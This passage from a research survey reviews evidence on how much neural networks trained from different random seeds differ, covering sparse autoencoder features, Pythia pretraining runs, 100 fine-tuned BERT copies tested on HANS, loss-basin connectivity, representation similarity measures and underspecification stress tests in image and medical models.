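Even features that match may not be interchangeable, because of the rotation between seeds that *Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70M model did worse on a model from another seed than predicting the average representation every time, until the researcher corrected for the rotation. The same explanation held for checkpoints of a single run, so a tool built for an early checkpoint could fail on a later one even if the features stay the same. The preprint has a single author, and the result needs independent confirmation.

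### Different features from the same network

Autoencoders themselves can introduce much more variation than they did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the autoencoders' initial weights differed.

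They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. Each feature has two directions, one for detecting it and one for reconstructing the representation. A pair counted as shared if matching by either direction gave the same pair and the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

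Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this explanation scored as fairly accurate in an automated test. Its closest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

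The share of matching features depends heavily on the autoencoder. Overlap fell with more features and rose with longer training. Features overlapped more in autoencoders that penalize total activation, like those in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, than in autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used the same matching method on autoencoders with only 15 features, trained on a reasoning model's representations of whole sentences. An average of 93.3% of the features matched across five seeds.

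Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's representations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. Unmatched features are therefore weak evidence that two networks differ. An identical copy of Llama 3 8B would have failed to match on 70% of its features by this test. The broad divisions that a very small autoencoder finds are more reliable, but they leave out the detail in which two networks might differ.

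### Repeated pretraining runs

Comparing outputs avoids these problems, but it requires training the same language model from scratch several times, which is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs to go with five existing ones. The 50 runs cover ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

The team measured how often models from different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed until training ended at step 143,000. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

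Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge. On these questions, each model's answers moved closer to its own final answers after step 10,000, but models from different seeds did not move closer to one another, and their answers still agreed only moderately.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used KL divergence to compare the full next-token probability distributions of five of the seeds at each size. The comparison covered 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases.

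| Steps | Differences between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Fall sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rise sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Fall slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | Refining their use of context |

The models kept getting better at predicting text throughout, even when they became less alike for a time. The last phase began at about the time the models got better at learning from context, which suggests that induction heads formed then. Fehlauer and colleagues speculate that these heads may help stabilize training. They also warn that the gradual increase in the learning rate during the first steps may have influenced the early phases.

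Larger models converged faster, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* (Smith, Reddy and Schwab, presented to the American Physical Society in 2026) extends the comparison to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The versions differed in initial weights, data order, or which part of the data they were trained on. Their outputs differed but became more similar over training. The conference abstract gives no figures, so it supports the trend but doesn't show its size.

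### Outlier runs

Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues examined, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, had a sudden jump in training loss and ended with far lower accuracy than the other eight runs at that size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) confirms that the outputs of these two models differed much more from those of the rest. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their sample, so their results for the largest size may understate how closely ordinary runs agree.

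In the two runs, statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and how much they vary, departed from the normal course long before accuracy fell. But to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from these statistics, the team needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Failures were more frequent in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), where three of eight runs with an ordinary training procedure did not converge properly. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. The researchers excluded the failed runs before comparing the models' internals. This is reasonable for studying successful models, but any agreement they find holds only for runs that pass a quality check.

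Larger models can also vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data was fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three standard runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. An average over many tasks can therefore look stable while individual abilities differ between seeds.

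### Whether common features recur more than rare ones

Models trained from different seeds might be expected to agree mainly on common features, since they see many examples of those and few of rare ones. Their outputs fit this expectation. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models converged best where the next token was frequent, and better for function words such as "the" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Where the next token was rare, the models ended training further apart than they had started, but they had started close together because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. The weaker convergence on rare tokens agrees with Bangachev and colleagues' finding that representations of rare words match less well across models.

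The evidence from features is mixed. Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on the same network and found that the features that activated most often tended to appear in all nine, while those that activated least often tended to appear in only one. Between these extremes, many unshared features activated more often than shared ones. The result therefore shows which features autoencoders find reliably, and gives only indirect evidence about which features networks learn.

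Universal neurons in GPT-2 activate less often than other neurons in the same layer. This does not necessarily mean that their features are less common, because a neuron that combines several features will activate more often than one devoted to a single feature.

Gurnee and colleagues also found groups of universal neurons in the same model that seemed to be duplicates, though their weights were rarely alike. The neurons in a group may share a common feature but each respond to different rare ones as well. Or each may estimate the same feature independently, with the model combining the estimates to reduce error. The difference in weights fits both explanations. If the first is right, two neurons could look equivalent on almost all text and still respond differently to an unusual input.

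Small samples make rare features hard to study. Lan and colleagues matched features on 30,000 tokens or fewer in their main comparisons. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 30,000.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Of these studies, the one on induction heads used unfamiliar inputs most deliberately. Olsson and colleagues identified the heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are very unlike ordinary text. A head qualified only if it attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence and raised that token's probability. Models that form such heads therefore share an ability that extends beyond the training distribution.

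Models with induction heads probably also share the rule's weakness. Olsson and colleagues point out that the rule works on unfamiliar text only as long as patterns from earlier in the text continue. Where the pattern changes, as it does at "Mrs Potter", strong induction heads push every model that has them toward the same wrong answer. Other parts of a model can counteract this push, so two models with induction heads may still give different final answers.

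The studies of neurons and autoencoder features mostly used ordinary text from large collections. Wang et al. and Lan et al. got similar results when they repeated some comparisons on other datasets, so their findings are less likely to depend on one collection. These results don't establish that the features would still match on text chosen to be unlike the training data.

For outputs, Fehlauer and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared seeds on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. The differences between seeds went through broadly the same phases as on ordinary text. But they measured only how each model divided its probability between the two sentences in a pair, so they could not detect disagreement about other text the models might have written.

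## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 separate copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The copies gave nearly the same answers on familiar kinds of sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen also tested them on unfamiliar sentences designed to expose particular shortcuts. On one kind, the worst copies were wrong every time, while the best were right about two-thirds of the time.

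### What varied between the runs

The copies learned natural language inference from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him".

McCoy and colleagues put a classifier with random initial weights on top of BERT and trained the two together for three epochs. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples differed between runs. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights, so the copies had far more in common than networks trained from scratch. The team conjectured that repeating the pretraining too might have produced even more variation.

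On 9,815 MNLI examples that the copies had not seen in training, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only about 72%, so the copies shared most of their mistakes. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

Some of those 526 examples probably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. In one, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows another animal, Gray Cloud. The hypothesis swaps the two names, and none of the 100 copies classified the pair as a contradiction.

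### The word-overlap shortcut

A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. This assumption holds when the premise is "The authors were supported by the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The tourists supported the authors", but fails when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor".

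McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick had earlier built a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut and two related ones. For each shortcut, it has five kinds of examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut | What a model using it assumes | Accuracy of the 100 copies where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
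|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | 93% to 98% | 5% to 55% |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken string of its words | 98% to 100% | 1% to 14% |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it | 96% to 100% | 3% to 24% |

The copies varied most where word overlap gives the wrong answer. On sentences that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Because there are only two labels, the best and worst copies must have disagreed on 66.2% of these examples. On MNLI, pairs of copies disagreed on 6.9% of examples on average.

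The copies varied much less in the other five categories, though they were often wrong together. For example, when the hypothesis repeated the main clause of the premise, the copies scored 100% where the premise implied the hypothesis, as in "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced", and 0% to 3% where it did not, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned". They must all have answered "entailment" almost every time. On some types of example, accuracy varied more than the category averages show. It ranged from 14% to 70% on examples such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply "The senators ran".

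Training on MNLI did not determine how the copies would treat swapped sentences, so this is a case of underspecification. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights where any small change increases the loss. If several are equally easy to reach, the seed determines where a run ends. They propose using models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more sentence structures, but they tested neither.

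Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had produced similar results. In one cited by McCoy and colleagues, 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All 50 scored above 99% on familiar data, but on the unfamiliar set where their scores varied most, accuracy ranged from near zero to over 90%. The BERT copies showed such differences after training on ordinary sentences, in a dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

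### Changes during a single run

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) used ten seeds to track how BERT's accuracy changed during fine-tuning, which comparing finished copies cannot show. Accuracy changed smoothly on MNLI but fluctuated widely on HANS and on a test of numerical reasoning. Scores on the numerical test could differ greatly between neighboring checkpoints.

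Engineers often choose which checkpoint to keep by its score on familiar data. During training, scores on the standard test sets rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but they correlated only weakly with scores on most of the specialized tests. A checkpoint chosen for its MNLI score could therefore do unusually well or badly on HANS by chance.

Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to similar examples within a test set, which a network tends to get right or wrong together. If 1,000 examples each had an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly, the total score would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. If the answers were instead all right or all wrong, with equal probability, it would be 50 points. HANS contains many sentences of the same form, so a small change in how a network handles that form can change its score a lot. A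 jump in the score does not prove that the network replaced its whole method of inference.

The finished models also varied between seeds for BERT and two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in two sizes. The best and worst runs differed by as much as 4 points on HANS as a whole and 10 points on the numerical test. McCoy and colleagues found much larger differences in individual HANS categories, which are not visible in an average over all of them.

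### Two regions of low loss

If the copies had learned different mechanisms, more training might still have brought them together. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this by mixing the weights of the same 100 models. For two models with weights A and B, they computed

mixed weights = α·A + (1 − α)·B

for values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the loss of each mixture on MNLI. If the loss rises between the two ends, there is a barrier. With a loss of 0.45 at both ends and 0.60 halfway, for example, the barrier is 0.15 high.

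Two models can behave identically even if there is a barrier between them. Suppose a model predicts u·v·x and has to learn the answer x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same predictions for every input, but halfway between them the weights are (0, 0) and the prediction is always zero. Models with no barrier between them can also behave differently. In the two-weight model, every mixture of (1, 1) and (2, 0) fits the training data perfectly, but the two ends give different answers on the input (1, −1). To find out whether barriers are related to behavior, researchers have to compare them with results on unfamiliar inputs.

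Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst models on the HANS examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Paths within each group had little or no barrier, while paths between the groups tended to have a large one. The team then used only MNLI data to group all 100 models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between them. This produced clusters of 88 and 12 models, which the team interprets as separate basins of the loss. Differences in neuron order could also have created barriers between otherwise equivalent networks, but when the team tried to align the neurons, the best alignment left their order unchanged.

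The team repeated the analysis on two other tasks, with 100 copies of BERT that learned to recognize duplicate questions and 48 that learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Each row of the table uses its own scoring scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Average score, larger cluster | Average score, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar | 0.844 | 0.839 |
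| HANS examples where word overlap fails | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions, familiar | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, familiar | 0.601 | 0.600 (one model) |
| Grammar, examples from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) |

On HANS, the larger cluster did three times as well as the smaller one, but its average of 30% was below chance. Models in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Models that avoided the constituent shortcut tended to be in the smaller cluster. Thus the seed mostly determined which kind of shortcut a model used, and neither cluster had reliably learned to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

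Scores on familiar data were also somewhat informative. On MNLI, the clusters differed by half a percentage point, more than twice the standard deviation within each. For duplicate questions, the score on familiar data predicted the barriers better than the score on the test with rearranged words, and the team acknowledges that the rearranged-word test may not capture what distinguishes the two clusters.

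### What the barriers imply for a later swap

Training moves a network by small steps that mostly reduce the loss, so a barrier makes it harder for the network to move directly from one mechanism to the other. Juneja and colleagues examined the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the clusters tended to drift toward the larger cluster, while those near the center of either cluster moved further in.

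Most of these runs stayed in the same cluster for the rest of fine-tuning, and those that changed clusters usually moved in a predictable direction. But this stability depended on where a run had settled early on, which varied by seed. Hubinger and Hebbar would call this high path dependence.

The barriers lie on straight paths, so they do not rule out a later switch from one mechanism to the other. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two kinds of MNLI model along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant. The loss on HANS rose to a peak along these paths, so a network switching mechanisms could get worse on unfamiliar sentences before it got better, while its MNLI score hardly changed.

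In the two-weight model, weight decay moved the weights along such a path of equal training loss. The duplicate-question runs also used weight decay, but most models stayed in their clusters. Those runs lasted only three epochs, though, while the modular addition networks needed thousands to replace their stored answers.

The separation also depends on the pretrained model and the training procedure. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but much more pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap examples and formed no clear clusters, though some barriers between them were just as high. Clustering weakened in BERT when the team trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With the rest of the network fixed, this first stage has a single optimum, so every run starts fine-tuning from a similar point.

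### Where in the network the copies diverge

To locate the difference, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another (*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023). They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap examples and stitched every pair. Stitching usually requires a trained adapter, but they could connect these models directly because all of them came from the same pretrained BERT.

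When the first model supplied only early layers, the combined network lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, whichever groups the two models came from. When the first model supplied more than about 75% of the layers, accuracy dropped significantly for pairs from different groups but hardly at all for pairs from the same group. BERT has 12 layers, so the groups differ mainly in roughly the last three.

The early layers' compatibility is only weak evidence of convergence, because all the copies started with the same early layers and fine-tuning may have changed them too little to make them incompatible. The late layers also started out the same, but they diverged during fine-tuning.

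Brown and colleagues also compared the models' representations with CKA, the similarity score for overall geometry, and found a difference in the same late layers. In the main text, they write that CKA is significantly higher between the two groups than within them, which would make the best and worst models more alike than models of the same kind. That sentence almost certainly has the direction reversed, because in the appendix they describe the same CKA plot as showing that the groups' features diverge in late layers, and an accompanying plot of distances derived from CKA shows two distinct clusters.

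The comparison left out the 80 models in the middle, and the team did not try to sort models into groups by stitching or CKA alone. Still, using only MNLI sentences, the comparison found an internal difference related to behavior on HANS. It is harder to tell whether a similarity score can predict that behavior for each model.

### Predicting off-distribution accuracy from similarity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this on all 100 models. They used the model with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap examples as a reference. For every other model, they measured how far its representations of MNLI sentences were from the reference model's, and how much lower its HANS accuracy was. If similarity scores capture what matters for behavior, models with more distant representations should have larger gaps in accuracy.

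The table compares three measures of the distance between representations: CKA, Procrustes distance and a weighted form of canonical correlation. Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The weighted canonical correlation counts directions more heavily when they account for more of the representation. For each measure, the table gives the rank correlation between distance and the models' accuracy gaps, averaged over layers. A value of 1 would mean that distance ranks the gaps perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

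| Models | Off-distribution test | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies from one pretrained BERT | HANS, where word overlap fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT models from 10 pretraining runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 smaller models | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures predicted HANS accuracy to some extent, and CKA did worst. Ding and colleagues attribute this to CKA depending mostly on a representation's strongest directions. Suppose one representation varies along two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and another lacks the weaker direction but is otherwise identical. Their CKA is still 0.99995. Procrustes distance, after both representations are scaled to the same overall size, is about 0.5% of its maximum. Relative to each measure's range, that is roughly a hundred times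 the change in CKA. A mechanism that matters mainly on unusual inputs could depend on such a weak direction.

In a related test, the team removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They had to remove 97% of them before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two pretraining seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on that layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). CKA can therefore stay high even when a layer has lost much of its usable information.

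The correlations with HANS accuracy were highest in the middle layers. For CKA, the correlation reached 0.66 in layer 7 and fell to 0.19 in layer 12. This does not fully match the late split that Brown and colleagues found. But they compared only the extremes, whereas Ding and colleagues ranked all 100 models by their distance from a single one. Small differences in the middle layers may correlate with accuracy across the whole range yet be too small to disrupt a stitched network.

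Ding and colleagues point out that their measures detected differences in off-distribution behavior using only familiar sentences. But they used HANS to choose the reference model. A developer without a test like HANS could measure how much two models differed but wouldn't know which one to trust.

The link nearly disappeared in the 100 smaller models, which came from ten pretraining runs with ten fine-tuning seeds each. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because these models varied less in off-distribution accuracy, which left less to predict, or because it is harder for a measure to account for differences from pretraining and fine-tuning at once. The model size and the tests also changed, so the experiment does not establish that the pretraining seeds weakened the link. Image classifiers trained from 100 seeds gave average correlations of only about 0.06 on distorted images.

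*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) found a similar mismatch on an artificial language with nested structure. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on which representation the researchers compared.

### Whether current language models behave the same way

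BERT is small by current standards, and all 100 runs adapted it in the same way. Studies of later models confirm that the fine-tuning seed still matters, but the size of its effect varies widely.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on fine-tuning several language models with five seeds each and testing how they respond to unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than the original, but the size of the increase was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

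Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases in two larger models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One example is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned each model with three seeds and also swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. The seed affected the biases somewhat, and slightly more than it affected abilities such as factual knowledge. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

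Starting from a shared pretrained model made the outcome fairly predictable for these biases, but not for BERT on swapped sentences. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, and three seeds could easily miss a rare outcome. Only 12 of the 100 BERT models were in the smaller cluster, so three random runs would have missed it about 68% of the time. In the grammar task, only one run in 48 differed from the rest.

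Scores on familiar data can also vary more than they did on MNLI. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy on standard language tests over five fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but only about 0.3 on identifying duplicate questions. The paper suggests that larger datasets or simpler decisions may explain the more stable results. These scores are in-distribution, so they do not show how far the same models would diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

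None of these later experiments repeats the full BERT comparison, with 100 runs and a test aimed at a known shortcut, on a model as capable as today's leading systems. Such a model might answer every HANS question correctly, since better pretraining already helped RoBERTa do better than BERT. Its copies would then agree on these sentences, but researchers would need new tests to find out whether the copies differ on something else the training data leave open.

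## Stress tests of image, medical and text models that differ only in random seed

The fine-tuned copies of BERT scored similarly on familiar sentences but very differently on some unfamiliar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same pattern in image classifiers, medical systems and other language models. They call a training pipeline (the data, the model design and the training procedure together) underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors may behave differently on other data, and an engineer cannot tell from the held-out score which one she has.

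D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but about 8% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 58% with the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D, much as the two-weight model's answer on (1, −1) depends on its starting weights.

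### The protocol

Neural networks have too many weights for this kind of calculation, so the team used an experiment instead:

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only a detail that should not matter, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score almost equally on held-out data.
3. Compare the models on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to check one property that the application needs.

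Some stress tests compare accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others apply the same change to every input, such as blurring each image. Still others alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

If the models' stress-test scores differ, D'Amour and colleagues compare the spread with the spread on held-out data. They also check whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores, which would mean the models were not equally good to begin with. Finally, they check whether the differences are systematic or just the chance variation that any finite test produces.

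The protocol can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out, because changing the seed reaches only some of the possible solutions.

### Damaged photographs and unusual settings

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, Big Transfer (BiT), from a single network already trained on a much larger image collection. The first stress test, ImageNet-C, uses the ordinary test photographs with artificial damage, applied here at the highest intensity. The second, ObjectNet, contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

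| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Changing the brightness lowered the accuracy of every copy of ResNet-50 by about 15 points. Pixelation lowered it by 56 points on average, but the size of the drop depended on the seed. If the 50 scores were normally distributed, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on the undamaged photographs was at most weakly related to accuracy on the damaged ones.

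A uniform drop suggests a cause shared by all the copies, such as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image may not have contained, so any classifier that did as well as possible on the training distribution would have to use them. Separately trained copies would then converge on the same bad solution and fail on unmarked skin, and testing one copy would be enough to predict how the others would fail.

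Variation between copies shows that the data, design and training procedure do not determine a model's behavior, so testing one copy is a poor guide to how another will behave. Some copies match the weaker ones on held-out accuracy and do better on the stress test, so good held-out accuracy does not require the weaker copies' failures.

Two copies of a model can disagree often and also share many mistakes in the same test. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects. They agreed on the other 49.1% of the ObjectNet photographs, but both were right on at most 25.9% of the photographs, so on average two copies gave the same wrong label to at least 23%.

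### Retinas, skin and hospital records

In one medical case, the team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random initialization at the fine-tuning stage. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set.

The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so noisier scores were expected. Even accounting for this, the extra variation was hard to explain by chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also had almost identical calibration (how well a predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease) on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

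The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For three of the four types tested, the differences were consistent with sampling noise. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, but four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one value that low by luck. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

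They also trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. For the stress test, they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, because these details partly reflect hospital routine, which can differ elsewhere. The scores fell and spread further apart. In two networks of the same design, the changes reversed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times in each network.

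In a preliminary experiment, a network that never received the time of day did equally well on held-out records. The engineers could therefore leave that input out to prevent a network from relying on it, without lowering the score.

### Language models with different pretraining seeds

McCoy and colleagues had suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining would add variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models with 20 different seeds. On HANS and most of the other stress tests for inference, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to resemble one another more than those fine-tuned from different ones. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites another study of pretraining seeds, which found that the resulting models differed more on off-distribution tasks.

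A model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless both tested the same property. A developer who picks the seed with the best HANS score therefore has little reason to expect that model to handle negation, for example, better than the others.

Another experiment tested 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. The team measured whether each model rated "a woman is walking" as closer than "a man is walking" to sentences such as "a nurse is walking" or "a mechanic is walking". The correlation between this difference and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their ratings of ordinary sentences matched human ratings about equally well (0.87 to 0.90).

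Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but attributed them to small or unreliable tests rather than real differences between models. That explanation fits the sentence ratings less well, because the main pattern of disagreement among 20 copies with the same pretraining separated models that treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory from models that did not.

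### Same or different

In the experiments so far, most scores varied over a continuous range. But in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found cases in which the seeds fell into two separate groups. Their networks had to decide whether two objects in an image were identical. The team fine-tuned each network on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, or photographs of real objects) and tested it on the other three.

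Two networks generalized best, both pretrained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions. One was a vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles, with median accuracies of 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on shapes and 96.7% on photographs. The other was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on characters. The researchers ran each configuration with five seeds, starting from the same pretrained weights and varying only the batching of the training data.

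Four of the five transformer runs scored close to 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, while the fifth did substantially worse on all three. Three of the five ResNet runs generally scored above 80%, and the other two did much worse on all three. A median over five runs does not show how badly the worst two did.

Since the same runs failed on every unfamiliar kind of object, they probably learned a different rule for comparing objects, though test scores alone cannot identify it. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order of the examples helps determine whether a network finds the general solution. Five runs are too few to estimate how often networks fail to find it, since one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to about 70%.

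The choice of training images had a more predictable effect. When the team fine-tuned the transformer on colored shapes, its median accuracy on squiggles was 50.0%, no better than guessing. The model also tended to classify two objects as the same if they matched in color and texture but not in shape. Fine-tuning on gray silhouettes of the shapes almost eliminated this error.

### Whether more data or larger models reduce the spread

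These networks are small by current standards. Huh and colleagues argue that more tasks leave fewer solutions, which suggests that larger models with broader training should vary less. The comparison between ResNet-50 and BiT gives mixed support. The spread between copies was smaller for BiT on pixelated images but larger on images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 scored only 9% on the contrast test, which left little room for variation and may explain part of the increase.

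BiT copies disagreed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet photographs, half as many as the ResNet-50 copies. However, the BiT copies disagreed 2.7 times as often on ObjectNet as on familiar photographs of the same kinds of objects, compared with 2.1 times for ResNet-50. The BiT copies also shared their pretraining, which should have made them more alike.

Recent studies of ordinary performance differ on whether larger models vary less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models by reinforcement learning, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of their scores was at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that neither larger models nor more training reduced the relative spread between image generators. Their scores on a standard measure of image quality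 varied by 1% to 2% of the average at nearly every size and stage of training.

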